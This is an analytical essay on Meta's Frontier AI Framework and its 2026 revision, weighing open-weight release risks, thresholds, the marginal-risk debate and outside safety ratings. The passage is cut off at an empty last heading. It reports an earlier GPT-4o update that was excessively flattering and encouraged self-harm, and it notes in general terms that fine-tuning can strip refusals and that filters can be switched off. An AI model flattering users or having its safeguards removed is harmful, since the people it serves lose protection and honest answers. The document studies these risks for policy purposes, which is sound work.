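# Does Meta's Frontier AI Framework adequately address catastrophic risk from open-weight releases?

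## What Meta's framework says and how it changed in 2026

Meta's Frontier AI Framework is a voluntary policy that sets out when the company would hold back an AI model, or stop building one, because the model could help somebody cause a catastrophe. Meta published it in February 2025 and replaced it in April 2026 with a new version, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Twelve companies had published policies of this kind by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research group that tests AI models. Meta's policy raises a particular difficulty because Meta wrote it while giving away its Llama models for others to download and change.

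### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that it uses to turn an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Few such models are open source, though people often call them that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that Meta, for example, attaches restrictive conditions to its Llama licences and publishes the code for running the models but not for training them.

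A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up controls it would keep if the model ran only on its own servers, most obviously the ability to withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found an April 2025 update of GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can still use and share it.

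A developer that releases a model's weights also loses control over its filters, the separate programs companies often run to screen what goes into a model and what comes out. The developer can ship filters with the weights, but whoever runs the model can switch them off without the developer seeing it.

A model refuses dangerous requests because its developer trained it to, but someone with the weights can train it further, which developers call fine-tuning, to remove those refusals or add new skills. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so defences can at best make the process onerous. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced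 attackers. Still, testing the model as Meta ships it does not test the modified version such an attacker would use.

### From the LLaMA leak to the Paris summit

Meta released its first LLaMA model in February 2023 to approved researchers only. On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests for access, somebody posted the whole model on the forum 4chan, as Computing reported in *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Meta said it would continue open research despite the leak, according to Fortune (2023).

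On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of a US Senate subcommittee on technology and the law, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg. They charged that Meta appeared to have "failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment in advance of release" and asked whether the company had any policy on when a model should not be available to the public.

In May 2024, Meta and fifteen other companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit opened. Meta's announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), cites the Seoul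 commitments and also calls open-sourcing AI "not optional" if America is to keep its lead.

### The first version, step by step

In the first version Meta (2025) reasons backwards from the harm. It starts with six catastrophic outcomes, three in cybersecurity and three in chemical and biological weapons:

- an automated break-in, from start to finish, to a large corporate network with best-practice protection
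- automated discovery and exploitation of critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them
- widespread economic damage from automated long-running scams
- the spread of known medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill
- the spread of high-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known agents, to highly skilled people
- the development of high-impact biological weapons with new properties

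For each outcome, Meta describes one or more threat scenarios, each covering an essential part of the path to that outcome. For each scenario, it lists enabling capabilities, the skills a model would need. In one scenario for the spread of medium-impact weapons, a small cell of unskilled people learns enough to succeed at complex laboratory work. The enabling capabilities include doctoral-level proficiency in the relevant speciality and the ability to summarise technical material for a lay reader.

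An outcome must meet four criteria to get on the list. It must be *plausible*, meaning that Meta can trace a causal path to it and simulate at least one scenario along that path. It must be *catastrophic*, with large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects. It must be *net new*, meaning that nobody could bring it about at that scale or cost, or with that level of skill, using existing tools and resources. And it must be *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning that the damage is immediate or no feasible measure can stop it. The last criterion excludes slow harms that could feasibly be stopped, however large.

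Meta first tests an early copy of the model. If the copy lacks the enabling capabilities, Meta continues training and compares the model's progress with a reference class of similar models, its own and other companies'. If the copy has them, Meta tests further, sometimes with an uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model's help and a control group attempts it with only textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Meta set no numerical pass mark because it judged the science too immature for one. It left the decision to expert deliberation and senior sign-off.

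Meta then rates the model moderate, high or critical. A *moderate* model gives no significant uplift towards any threat scenario, and Meta may release it. A *high* model gives significant uplift but does not enable anyone to carry out a scenario. Meta labels this rating "Do not release", restricts access to a core research team and works to reduce the risk to moderate. A *critical* model would "uniquely enable" a scenario in a way that Meta cannot mitigate in the planned deployment. In that case, Meta stops development and restricts access to a small number of experts.

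The critical rating depends on the word "uniquely". Meta defines a uniquely enabling model as an "essential controlling factor", one without which the scenario would not occur. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), published three days after the framework, asked whether a model still counts if another model, or a few human experts, could do the same. Read literally, the ratings also leave a gap. A model that enables a scenario which a rival model also enables is not critical, because it is not unique, and not high, because that rating covers only models that enable no scenario. Meta would presumably have rated such a model high, but the wording did not require it to.

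Meta could also lower a model's rating from critical to high. A threat scenario covers only part of the path to a catastrophic outcome, so a model might help an attacker through that part but not the next. Meta would therefore pause development and look for remaining barriers. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new threat scenarios and test the model again, after which the rating could drop to high. This is somewhat reasonable, since an attacker who cannot finish has not caused a catastrophe, but it let Meta respond to a crossed threshold by adding a further one.

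### What changed in April 2026

Meta dates the second version 7 April 2026. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which Meta published the next day, calls it "significantly updated and more rigorous". The change log in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists some changes that make the framework stricter and others that make it looser.

| Rating | First version | Second version |
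|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant uplift towards a threat scenario. "Release" | Could not substantially contribute to any scenario. "Deploy" |
| High | Significant uplift, but enables no scenario. "Do not release"; reduce risk to moderate | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. "Deploy with mitigations" that reduce risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. "Stop development" | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. "Develop with mitigations" |

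The new main standard, "substantially contribute", means that the model is "a material factor" in the outcome. This makes the critical level considerably stricter, because a model no longer has to be indispensable to the attacker, although half of the definition still uses "uniquely enable". Whether the high level is also stricter is less clear. The change log lists the new phrase as a replacement for "uniquely enable" at both levels, but the old high rating used "significant uplift", and it is hard to tell whether "a material factor" covers more models.

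Meta also added loss of control as a third area of risk, meaning that people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off a powerful AI system and have no feasible way of regaining that power. It tests for two outcomes that would come before this: losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment, and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. The framework lists nuclear and radiological weapons and the control of physical machines as subjects for research, but sets no thresholds for them.

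The second version of the framework gives the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk the decision to release a model, which the first version left to an unnamed "leadership team." It also gives employees a protected channel for reporting breaches. Meta now commits to publishing a preparedness report for every frontier release, open or closed, with the model's test results, its ratings before and after mitigation, and Meta's reasons for deploying it. Previously, Meta had promised only to continue sharing model cards and research papers.

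The framework now also includes some numerical thresholds. In cybersecurity, Meta starts with simple hacking puzzles. If a model solves at least 75% of the puzzles in any category, given ten attempts at each, it is provisionally rated high, and Meta will not deploy it in that form until it has run harder tests. Otherwise, the model stays at moderate. For chemical and biological risks, Meta gives an illustrative standard for models rated above moderate. They should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a benchmark called BioTIER, and at least 40% of the time under a typical set of attacks. A model could meet that standard while giving unsafe answers to as many as 60% of the questions under attack. Meta says it may require more for riskier deployments.

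Two further changes tighten the rules but are not listed in the change log. The first removes the route from critical to high. The second defines a "net new" outcome as one that nobody could bring about with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". Under the old wording, each capable model that any company released counted as an existing tool, so an outcome could in principle drop off the list because AI had already made it achievable. The new wording excludes such models from the baseline, but only for choosing outcomes. In uplift studies, the control group may still use existing AI models, so a new model can look harmless because earlier models already provided similar help.

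The clearest loosening is at the highest risk level, where "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations". Elsewhere in the second version, Meta writes that it will continue developing a critical model only once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower, which is close to a halt. But under the table of thresholds, catastrophic risks need only stay "within acceptable levels", a phrase Meta does not define. Meta also replaced its strict limits on access, which had been restricted to a small number of experts or a core research team, with a promise of "heightened access controls".

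The change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" is smaller than the wording suggests, because the first version already allowed Meta to release a high-risk model after reducing its risk to moderate. The second version states this option explicitly and requires Meta to validate the mitigations before release.

### What each version asks of an open release

Neither version has a separate, lower threshold for open weights. Both tie the rating to the planned deployment, so a model may be acceptable behind Meta's own filters but unacceptable as a download. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should also set their triggers more conservatively for open releases, since no later control will reduce the risk. They wrote that, as of November 2026, no one had yet set out thresholds specific to open-weight models.

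The first version contains little else about open-weight releases. Meta said it would test a model with the tools and supporting software that an attacker might add, and would consider costs and other barriers to misuse. It did not mention attackers who retrain the model. Its examples of mitigations included misuse filtering and blocking users by location, which do little once the weights are on someone else's computer. Meta listed monitoring open models after release as future research.

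In the second version, Meta addresses retraining directly. When it judges whether mitigations would hold for an open release, or for a service that lets customers fine-tune the model, it will also consider adversaries "capable of modifying model behavior through continued training". Before release, Meta will train the model in the risky domains itself to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it. Meta also says it would update the preparedness report if it later made an open release of a model that it first released as closed.

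This is an improvement, but it makes the final rating depend mostly on a single measurement. If Casper and colleagues are right that enough fine-tuning defeats any safeguard, refusals can do little to lower an open model's rating from high to moderate, so the rating before mitigation largely determines the final one. That rating is only as good as Meta's attempt to find the upper limit, and Meta does not say how much computing power or data it will use or how it will decide when to stop.

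### Which models count

Both versions apply only to "frontier" models, so none of these rules cover a model outside the definition. In the first version, Meta defined the term inconsistently. It used the Seoul wording in the introduction, models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, but wrote only "exceed" in the glossary. Under the glossary definition, a Llama model that only matched its best rivals was out of scope.

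The second version covers a new or substantially modified model if it is reasonably likely to be more capable, in any of the three risk areas, than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models anywhere. It also covers such a model if Meta used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it. Beating Meta's own previous best appears to be enough to meet the capability test, which makes it considerably wider than "exceed". As a backstop, the framework also covers any model at least as advanced as one that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a threat scenario if left unmitigated. A model that falls below the training threshold and is less capable than its predecessors is therefore not covered unless Meta has already made that finding about an equally advanced model.

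## Why Meta and open-source advocates think the framework is enough

Every AI company safety policy that METR compared in August 2024 set its limits by capability, applying stricter rules once a model could do a particular dangerous thing. Meta based its limits on outcomes instead, and its defence of the framework starts with that choice.

### Outcomes rather than capabilities

A model that finds flaws in software helps both the company that wants to patch them and the thief who wants to exploit them, so a rule that restricts every model with that skill also restricts patching. In the first version of the framework, Meta says its approach considers whether a model would actually enable harm, which avoids "over-ascribing risk" to a capability alone. Meta also expects a standard based on outcomes to last longer. Nobody knows which skills models will have in 2028, but the release of a pathogen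 would still be a catastrophe.

In deciding on release, Meta reasons that each threat scenario describes a step an attacker cannot skip, so a model that does not get the attacker past that step cannot bring about the catastrophe, whatever else it can do. This holds only if the step really is unavoidable and still blocks people. The first version's reliance on the word "uniquely" weakened this argument, but the second version mostly fixes the problem. Meta also concedes in the second version that it cannot claim to have anticipated every threat scenario.

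In practice, Meta still tests capabilities, because nobody can directly test whether a model would cause a pandemic. Meta differs from other developers mainly in how it interprets the results.

### What Zuckerberg said between 2024 and 2026

In his July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He wrote that it would spread the benefits of AI and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He argued that models learn from material already on the internet, so the test of safety should be whether a model helps an attacker more than a quick web search would. He added that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check. But on a podcast the same year, he said that opening a model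 might not be safe if AI capabilities changed significantly.

A year later, Zuckerberg included that caveat in the letter itself. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, dated 30 July 2025, he still wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence broadly, but wrote that it would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

Zuckerberg set out a fuller philosophy in a Wall Street Journal op-ed on 28 July 2026 (summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026) and in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August. The essay's central claim is that safety rests on a balance of power. Zuckerberg writes that if only one person had superintelligent hacking skills, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had those skills, defenders would use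 them to harden every system. He also said that Meta would resume releasing "some" open models, and that its independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them.

In 2024 Zuckerberg wanted models compared with a search engine, but by 2026 he was treating the wide distribution of very powerful AI as a safety measure in itself. Platformer objected that this turns AI safety into a question of who holds power, when the more pressing question is whether anyone can control the systems. The objection is a little harsh, since the essay has a section on keeping people in control, but that section is also mostly about the balance of power: people must direct the large majority of the world's AI computing power.

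The essay is also in tension with the framework. Zuckerberg writes that the "most dangerous scenario" is one in which leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves. But under the framework, Meta must keep a critical model for itself if it cannot reduce the model's risk. He does not say which principle Meta would follow.

The argument supports wide access more than it supports open weights. A free assistant on Meta's own servers would also reach billions of people, and Meta could still monitor it for misuse and switch it off.

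### The marginal-risk argument

The comparison with a web search is a short form of an argument that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, worked out in detail. One of the 25 authors, Joelle Pineau, was then at Meta. As advocates of openness use it, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. What counts against a release is the harm it would add. Harm that would happen anyway does not count.
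2. Attackers already have search engines, textbooks, closed models and older open ones.
3. Many existing defences work however the attacker got help. An email filter can catch a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it.
4. Defenders can adapt, partly by using the same models.
5. For most kinds of misuse, nobody has shown that open models add much harm once all this is taken into account.
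6. Open models bring benefits that restrictions would forfeit.

The conclusion is that developers should release a model unless there is evidence that the added harm outweighs the benefits.

Kapoor and colleagues support most of the premises but do not draw that conclusion. They offer a checklist for studying misuse: identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show what risk open models add, assess how hard that added risk is to defend against, and state the assumptions. When they applied it to seven earlier studies, they found six incomplete, though they stress that this does not make those studies wrong. In the first of their own two test cases, automated searches for software flaws, they judged the added risk to be low because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. In the second, sexual images of real people made without consent, they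 found considerable added risk because anyone could tune an open image model to depict a particular person. They also warn that the checklist cannot settle release decisions alone, since it does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of.

The US government took the same approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA. The report counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from closed models, the risk from other technologies such as search engines, and the risk from open models already released. NTIA concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out for the future, and recommended monitoring. It added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

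The fifth premise is now the most out of date. In July 2024 NTIA wrote that no current model gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. Two years later, Zuckerberg cited Hugging Face, the main host for open models, as a company that had used such models to patch vulnerabilities during a security incident. Models that can do this are presumably useful to attackers too, so the 2024 assessments need redoing before anyone relies on them.

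### If China publishes anyway

The second premise now has a more specific version, that Chinese companies will publish strong models whatever Meta does. Rigsby, in *Meta Expands Its Open-Weight AI Push*, names Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot as developers whose open models compete with leading American systems in some areas. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe the general problem that one company can freely publish a model another considers too dangerous to open. If so, restraint by Meta protects nobody and drives developers towards Chinese models. By August 2026 some American politicians were talking about banning open models, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. Zuckerberg replied that restricting foreign open models would not work, and that delaying American releases by even a month could end the country's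 lead.

This argument is strong when an equally capable Chinese model is already available to download, but it doesn't justify releasing a model that is ahead. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said the new Muse Spark 1.3 was ahead of any current Chinese model. Meta had not decided whether to publish the model's weights. If Wang was right, publishing them could give attackers abilities that no downloadable Chinese model offered.

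Chinese laboratories can also download American models. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade. Zuckerberg supports export controls on chips to slow foreign laboratories, but an open release gives those laboratories a model already trained on such chips.

### Inspection, defence and the spread of power

Meta said when it launched the framework that openness helps it manage risk, because it learns from outsiders' independent tests of its models. Kapoor and colleagues partly agree. Some safety research needs the weights, and closed developers regularly retire models, which stops others from repeating experiments. But access to weights does not ensure that anyone will look for problems, and many questions also require the training data, which open releases usually leave out. Timing is a worse problem for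 catastrophic risk, because most outsiders get the weights at the same moment as attackers. If outsiders then find something dangerous, Meta can fix it in the next model but not in copies already downloaded.

The argument that open models help defenders has better support, at least in cybersecurity. NTIA agreed that open models give more people access to defensive tools, though it noted that many developers do their most effective defence research internally. Zuckerberg argues that defenders will have more computing power than attackers, so they will get more out of the same model. He also proposes that laboratories give the government partly trained versions of new models so it can harden critical systems before release.

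He is less sure about biological weapons. He writes that there are few precedents, asks governments to control physical materials and speed up cures, and says the strategy should change if harmful examples emerge. That plan is workable for a closed model, but by the time an open model produces a harmful example, its developer can no longer do anything about that model.

Kapoor and colleagues see a benefit in spreading power by letting other developers decide what a model may do, whereas with a closed model one company decides for everyone. They doubt, however, that open models will make chips and computing less concentrated. Constellation Research points out that Meta makes its money from advertising and can give models away, which puts pressure on companies that need to sell theirs. Meta would therefore have a commercial reason to favour openness even if the safety argument were wrong, though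 that motive does not make the argument wrong.

### Many small steps, and the first large one

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small group using pre-AI tools has a 1% chance of completing a deadly project. Each new model multiplies that chance by 1.2, and developers ignore any increase below 25%. Each developer compares its model with the best one already available, finds a 20% increase, and releases it. After ten releases the chance is about 6.2% (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2), though every developer has followed the rule. If they had all compared their models with the pre-AI tools, the second model would have exceeded the limit, with an increase of 44% (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44).

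*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes this objection and finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the research group GovAI, calls the gradual version a "boiling frog" effect. It also describes a sudden version, in which one company drops its safeguards and many others follow at once.

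The best reply is that a fixed baseline has drawbacks too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Meta, acknowledges the danger of "risk creep" but warns that fixed standards could put a developer at a disadvantage to less careful competitors. In the example, refusing to release the tenth model would lower the danger only from 6.2% to about 5.2%, and not at all if a rival then released an equivalent. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, answers that with only three to ten frontier developers, one company's share should still be a third to a tenth of the total. Even a tenth of an intolerable risk would probably be intolerable.

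These objections don't defeat the marginal-risk approach itself, because a developer can measure added risk against any baseline. The cybersecurity scenarios in the framework's second version compare an attack's cost or speed with what would be feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities", which excludes earlier models from the baseline. Meta's uplift studies still include earlier models in theirs, so small increases in risk can accumulate across releases.

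Comparison with existing models is even less informative for the first model to cross a risk threshold, because no earlier model shows what will happen. NTIA recognized that most research covers released models, so evidence that would justify a restriction might arrive only after the release. It suggested watching closed models as an early warning, since open ones tend to match them within months or years. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the lag was 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Meta's answer is to model the threats in advance whenever it expects a model to bring new capabilities.

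Closed models give useful early warning as long as open models trail them. But this warning shows what a model can do under its developer's supervision. The first open model with the same skill is still the first that anyone can run unsupervised, and NTIA's comparison with closed models is meant to identify that difference.

### Why Meta refused to sign the EU code

Meta also preferred its own rules in Europe. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. On 18 July Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn that Meta would not sign. He wrote that the code created "legal uncertainties" for developers, went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" and would throttle frontier AI in Europe. He did not name the measures he objected to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the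 whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones. Signatories must have a written safety framework, which Meta already had, but they must also do several things Meta had not promised. They must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting it on the market, use independent evaluators in most cases, and report serious incidents by set deadlines. They must also assess loss of control and harmful manipulation, neither of which Meta's framework covered at the time. Kaplan had a point about the evaluators, since the Act allows either internal or independent testing. Özcan and colleagues note that, for open models, the code emphasises safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to downstream developers because monitoring models after release is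 so difficult.

Refusing to sign did not release Meta from the Act. The developer of a model with systemic risk must still test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Meta has to show by other means that it meets these duties, and the Commission has said it may ask non-signatories for more information.

Releasing a model's weights openly does not remove these duties. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation requirements, but Constantin points out that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure that automatically brings a new model under Meta's framework. The Commission's guidelines also deny the exemption to models whose licences restrict use by large companies, as Llama's do. Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter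 model that Meta released in August 2026 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, looks like a better candidate for the exemption.

The duties took effect in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The larger Muse Spark models came later, so any that count as systemic risks must comply now, whether or not Meta publishes their weights.

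## How outside raters and critics judge the framework

Meta's safety work has a poor reputation. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, listed Meta in December 2025 among the AI laboratories with "some of the worst grades possible" on a safety index. The index's experts grade whole companies, on matters from whistleblowing to child safety. Raters who assess only the framework's text place Meta closer to the middle, and sometimes above it.

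### What the text promises

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that studies how companies manage AI risk, first rated Meta in October 2024, four months before the framework came out. It assessed how companies searched their models for flaws, modelled threats and reduced risk. *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024) reported that SaferAI rated Meta and Mistral "very weak", OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak", and xAI last, with 0 out of 5.

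In July 2025 SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20%. Meta had scored 14% the year before, according to MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025). Meta's two scores aren't strictly comparable. SaferAI read everything the companies published in 2024, but Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explains that it scored only their frameworks in 2025.

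SaferAI's researchers set out the method in full in December 2025 in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). They drew 65 weighted criteria from risk-management practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored twelve companies on each criterion, from 0% if the company's framework never mentions the matter to 100% if its treatment is exemplary. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. The scores below come from the paper's March 2026 revision and apply to the first version of Meta's framework.

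| Dimension | What it covers | Meta | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Listing known risks, searching for unknown ones, tracing how each could lead to harm | 23% | 16% | 32% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Stating how much risk is acceptable and which measurements trigger which safeguards | 27% | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards against misuse, and checks that both keep working | 20% | 21% | 41% |
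| Risk governance | Who decides, who can object, who audits, what the company discloses | 15% | 20% | 49% |

Meta scored 21% overall, fourth behind Anthropic (34%), OpenAI (33%) and the Emirati company G42 (24%), whose framework SaferAI had helped to write. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 51%.

Meta had the best score of the twelve for modelling how risks turn into harm (41%) and for describing the outcomes it would not accept (75%). It also shared the top score, 50%, for its promise to halt development, although Stelling and colleagues objected that "uniquely enable" measures risk against what already exists. Its lowest scores were mostly for outside scrutiny and internal checks, including zeros for internal audit, oversight by a board committee, third-party review of its test methods, and protection for employees who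 speak up. It got 10% for its safeguards standard because it promised to reduce risk to "moderate" levels without defining "moderate".

The second version of Meta's framework should gain marks for covering loss of control, setting numerical thresholds and giving employees a reporting channel. It could also lose marks because Meta softened the wording "Stop development" and dropped its strict limits on who may use a dangerous model.

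Small differences between these scores mean little. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published earlier scores on the same criteria. Its *Risk Identification* (2025) gave Meta 33%, the highest of five leading companies. The revised paper gives Meta 23%, third among those five, though Meta had not rewritten its framework in between. Stelling and colleagues concede that scoring involves judgement, and they rechecked every company's marks whenever one company changed its framework. The finding that Meta is weak in governance seems more reliable, since the institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) gives it the same 15% as the revised paper.

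METR records which of nine common elements each company's policy contains, such as thresholds, security for model weights, conditions for halting development, and a schedule for tests. It does not score or rank the policies. Meta's first version contains all nine elements, as do the policies of only five other companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, G42 and Microsoft). But Meta's version covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and omits automated AI research, one of the three threats that METR found most often. In November 2026, METR's page still carried the December 2025 edition of this comparison, so it does not cover Meta's second version.

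METR and SaferAI disagree about one element, the timing of tests. METR counts it as present in Meta's first version, while SaferAI gives it 0%. METR looked for any stated timing, such as testing before deployment, but SaferAI wanted a fixed interval, measured in both months and growth in training compute. A policy can therefore include every element on METR's list and still commit the company to rather little.

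### How experts grade the company

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Independent experts grade each company on the American school scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. Meta, which had no framework yet, got an F in the first edition in December 2024. That edition used 42 indicators, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. Meta then got a D in both July and December 2025. In the December edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), it scored 1.10 and came sixth of eight. The index found that Meta was the only company with thresholds based on outcomes, but judged its trigger for mitigations too high.

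In July 2026, Meta rose to a D+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), scoring 1.32 points and placing fourth among nine companies. Seven experts judged 37 indicators in six domains. Each graded the domains closest to their expertise and decided how to weight the indicators. They gave Meta a C- for its safety framework, its best grade in any domain, and an F for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Six of the nine companies got an F in that domain. The panel did welcome Meta's new provisions on loss of control as a start.

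The reviewers credited the framework with "strong threat modeling" but called it inadequate on chemical and biological risks. They also complained that it "narrows what counts as in-scope risk", leaves thresholds undisclosed and gives the board no power over deployment decisions. The complaint about thresholds is overstated if they meant the second version, which includes some numerical ones. The complaint about the board was fair at the time, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and Zuckerberg didn't promise a role for Meta's independent directors until August.

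The panel's most serious charge is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. Meta weakened its pledge by changing "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", but didn't void it, because another part of the framework's second version still requires a near-halt. An outsider can't tell which of the two rules Meta would follow.

### Objections to the wording

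Early critics of the first version raised more specific problems. The Center for AI Policy welcomed Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release, then made several objections besides its complaint about "uniquely":

- Meta considered only misuse by people, although experts expected AI agents, which act with less supervision, to be a major trend that year.
- A model had to possess "all of" the enabling capabilities for a threat before it crossed a threshold, so a model that helped with one important step might not count.
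- Nothing in American law obliged Meta to keep its promises.

The framework's second version at least partly addresses the first of these criticisms by adding loss of control. It probably addresses the second too, because a model now has to be only "a material factor" in an outcome, and a model that gets an attacker through a single hard step could meet that standard.

California's Senate Bill 53 partly addresses the third objection, since Meta may now be breaking the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. However, Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A $1 million fine would also be small for Meta.

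Other early readers thought the threshold for cyberattacks was far too high. Meta's first cyber outcome has to be fully automated, so a model that did 90% of a corporate break-in and left the rest to a human criminal would not produce it. Meta could have rated such a model high for giving "significant" uplift, but it offered no way to measure "significant". In the second version, success on hacking puzzles triggers a provisional high rating, which should flag a model much earlier.

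The same readers found almost nothing on how Meta would assess risk and only a thin list of mitigations. The second version is plainly better here because it describes some of the tests and promises preparedness reports. Its standard for refusals is permissive, but it is at least numerical, so people can criticise it.

Critics also objected that Meta promised to stop development only if it could not mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Meta could therefore plan a narrower deployment, such as to a few vetted customers behind heavy filters, and keep developing the model. The second version partly closes this gap by also treating a model as critical if developing it further could contribute substantially to a threat scenario. The gap was never very useful to Meta for open-weight releases, because a company can't limit a download to vetted customers once others start copying it. Narrowing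 the deployment would mean withholding the weights, which most of these critics would want for a dangerous model.

Some critics also doubted that anyone could reliably separate a model that gives "significant uplift" from one that "enables" an attack, which was the difference between high and critical risk. Meta has since changed that distinction. However, the comparison group in its uplift studies still includes existing AI models, which critics of the first version had identified as a loophole.

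### Is it among the weakest?

On SaferAI's figures, it is wrong to claim that the text of Meta's framework is unusually weak. It ranks fourth of twelve, and eight of the twelve score 20% or less. The 2026 index supports the claim more than Meta's rank suggests. Four of the nine companies had published no framework, and Meta's C- puts it fourth among the five that had, ahead of only xAI. Meta's framework is weak in absolute terms on both measures, but so are nearly all the others, and no company reached 35% in SaferAI's revised scores.

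Such ratings may partly reward companies for writing long documents. Amazon earned SaferAI's top mark for security measures with nearly three pages of detail, and companies outside the five leading developers hold the best score on 24 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that ambitious promises may come more easily to companies under less pressure to carry them out. They also acknowledge that they check whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. A company could score well for having a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model, which is what critics said of Meta's cyber outcomes.

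But the objection doesn't help Meta, which scores better when raters judge its documents than when they judge its conduct. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas SaferAI put Meta a point ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to broader measures such as safety research and model cards. The 2026 index shows a similar pattern, with a C- for Meta's framework and a D- for current harms. Its panel also thought Meta had undermined a reasonable whistleblowing policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The index is limited, though, because the institute relies mainly on public information and cannot verify what companies report.

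### How much of this concerns open weights

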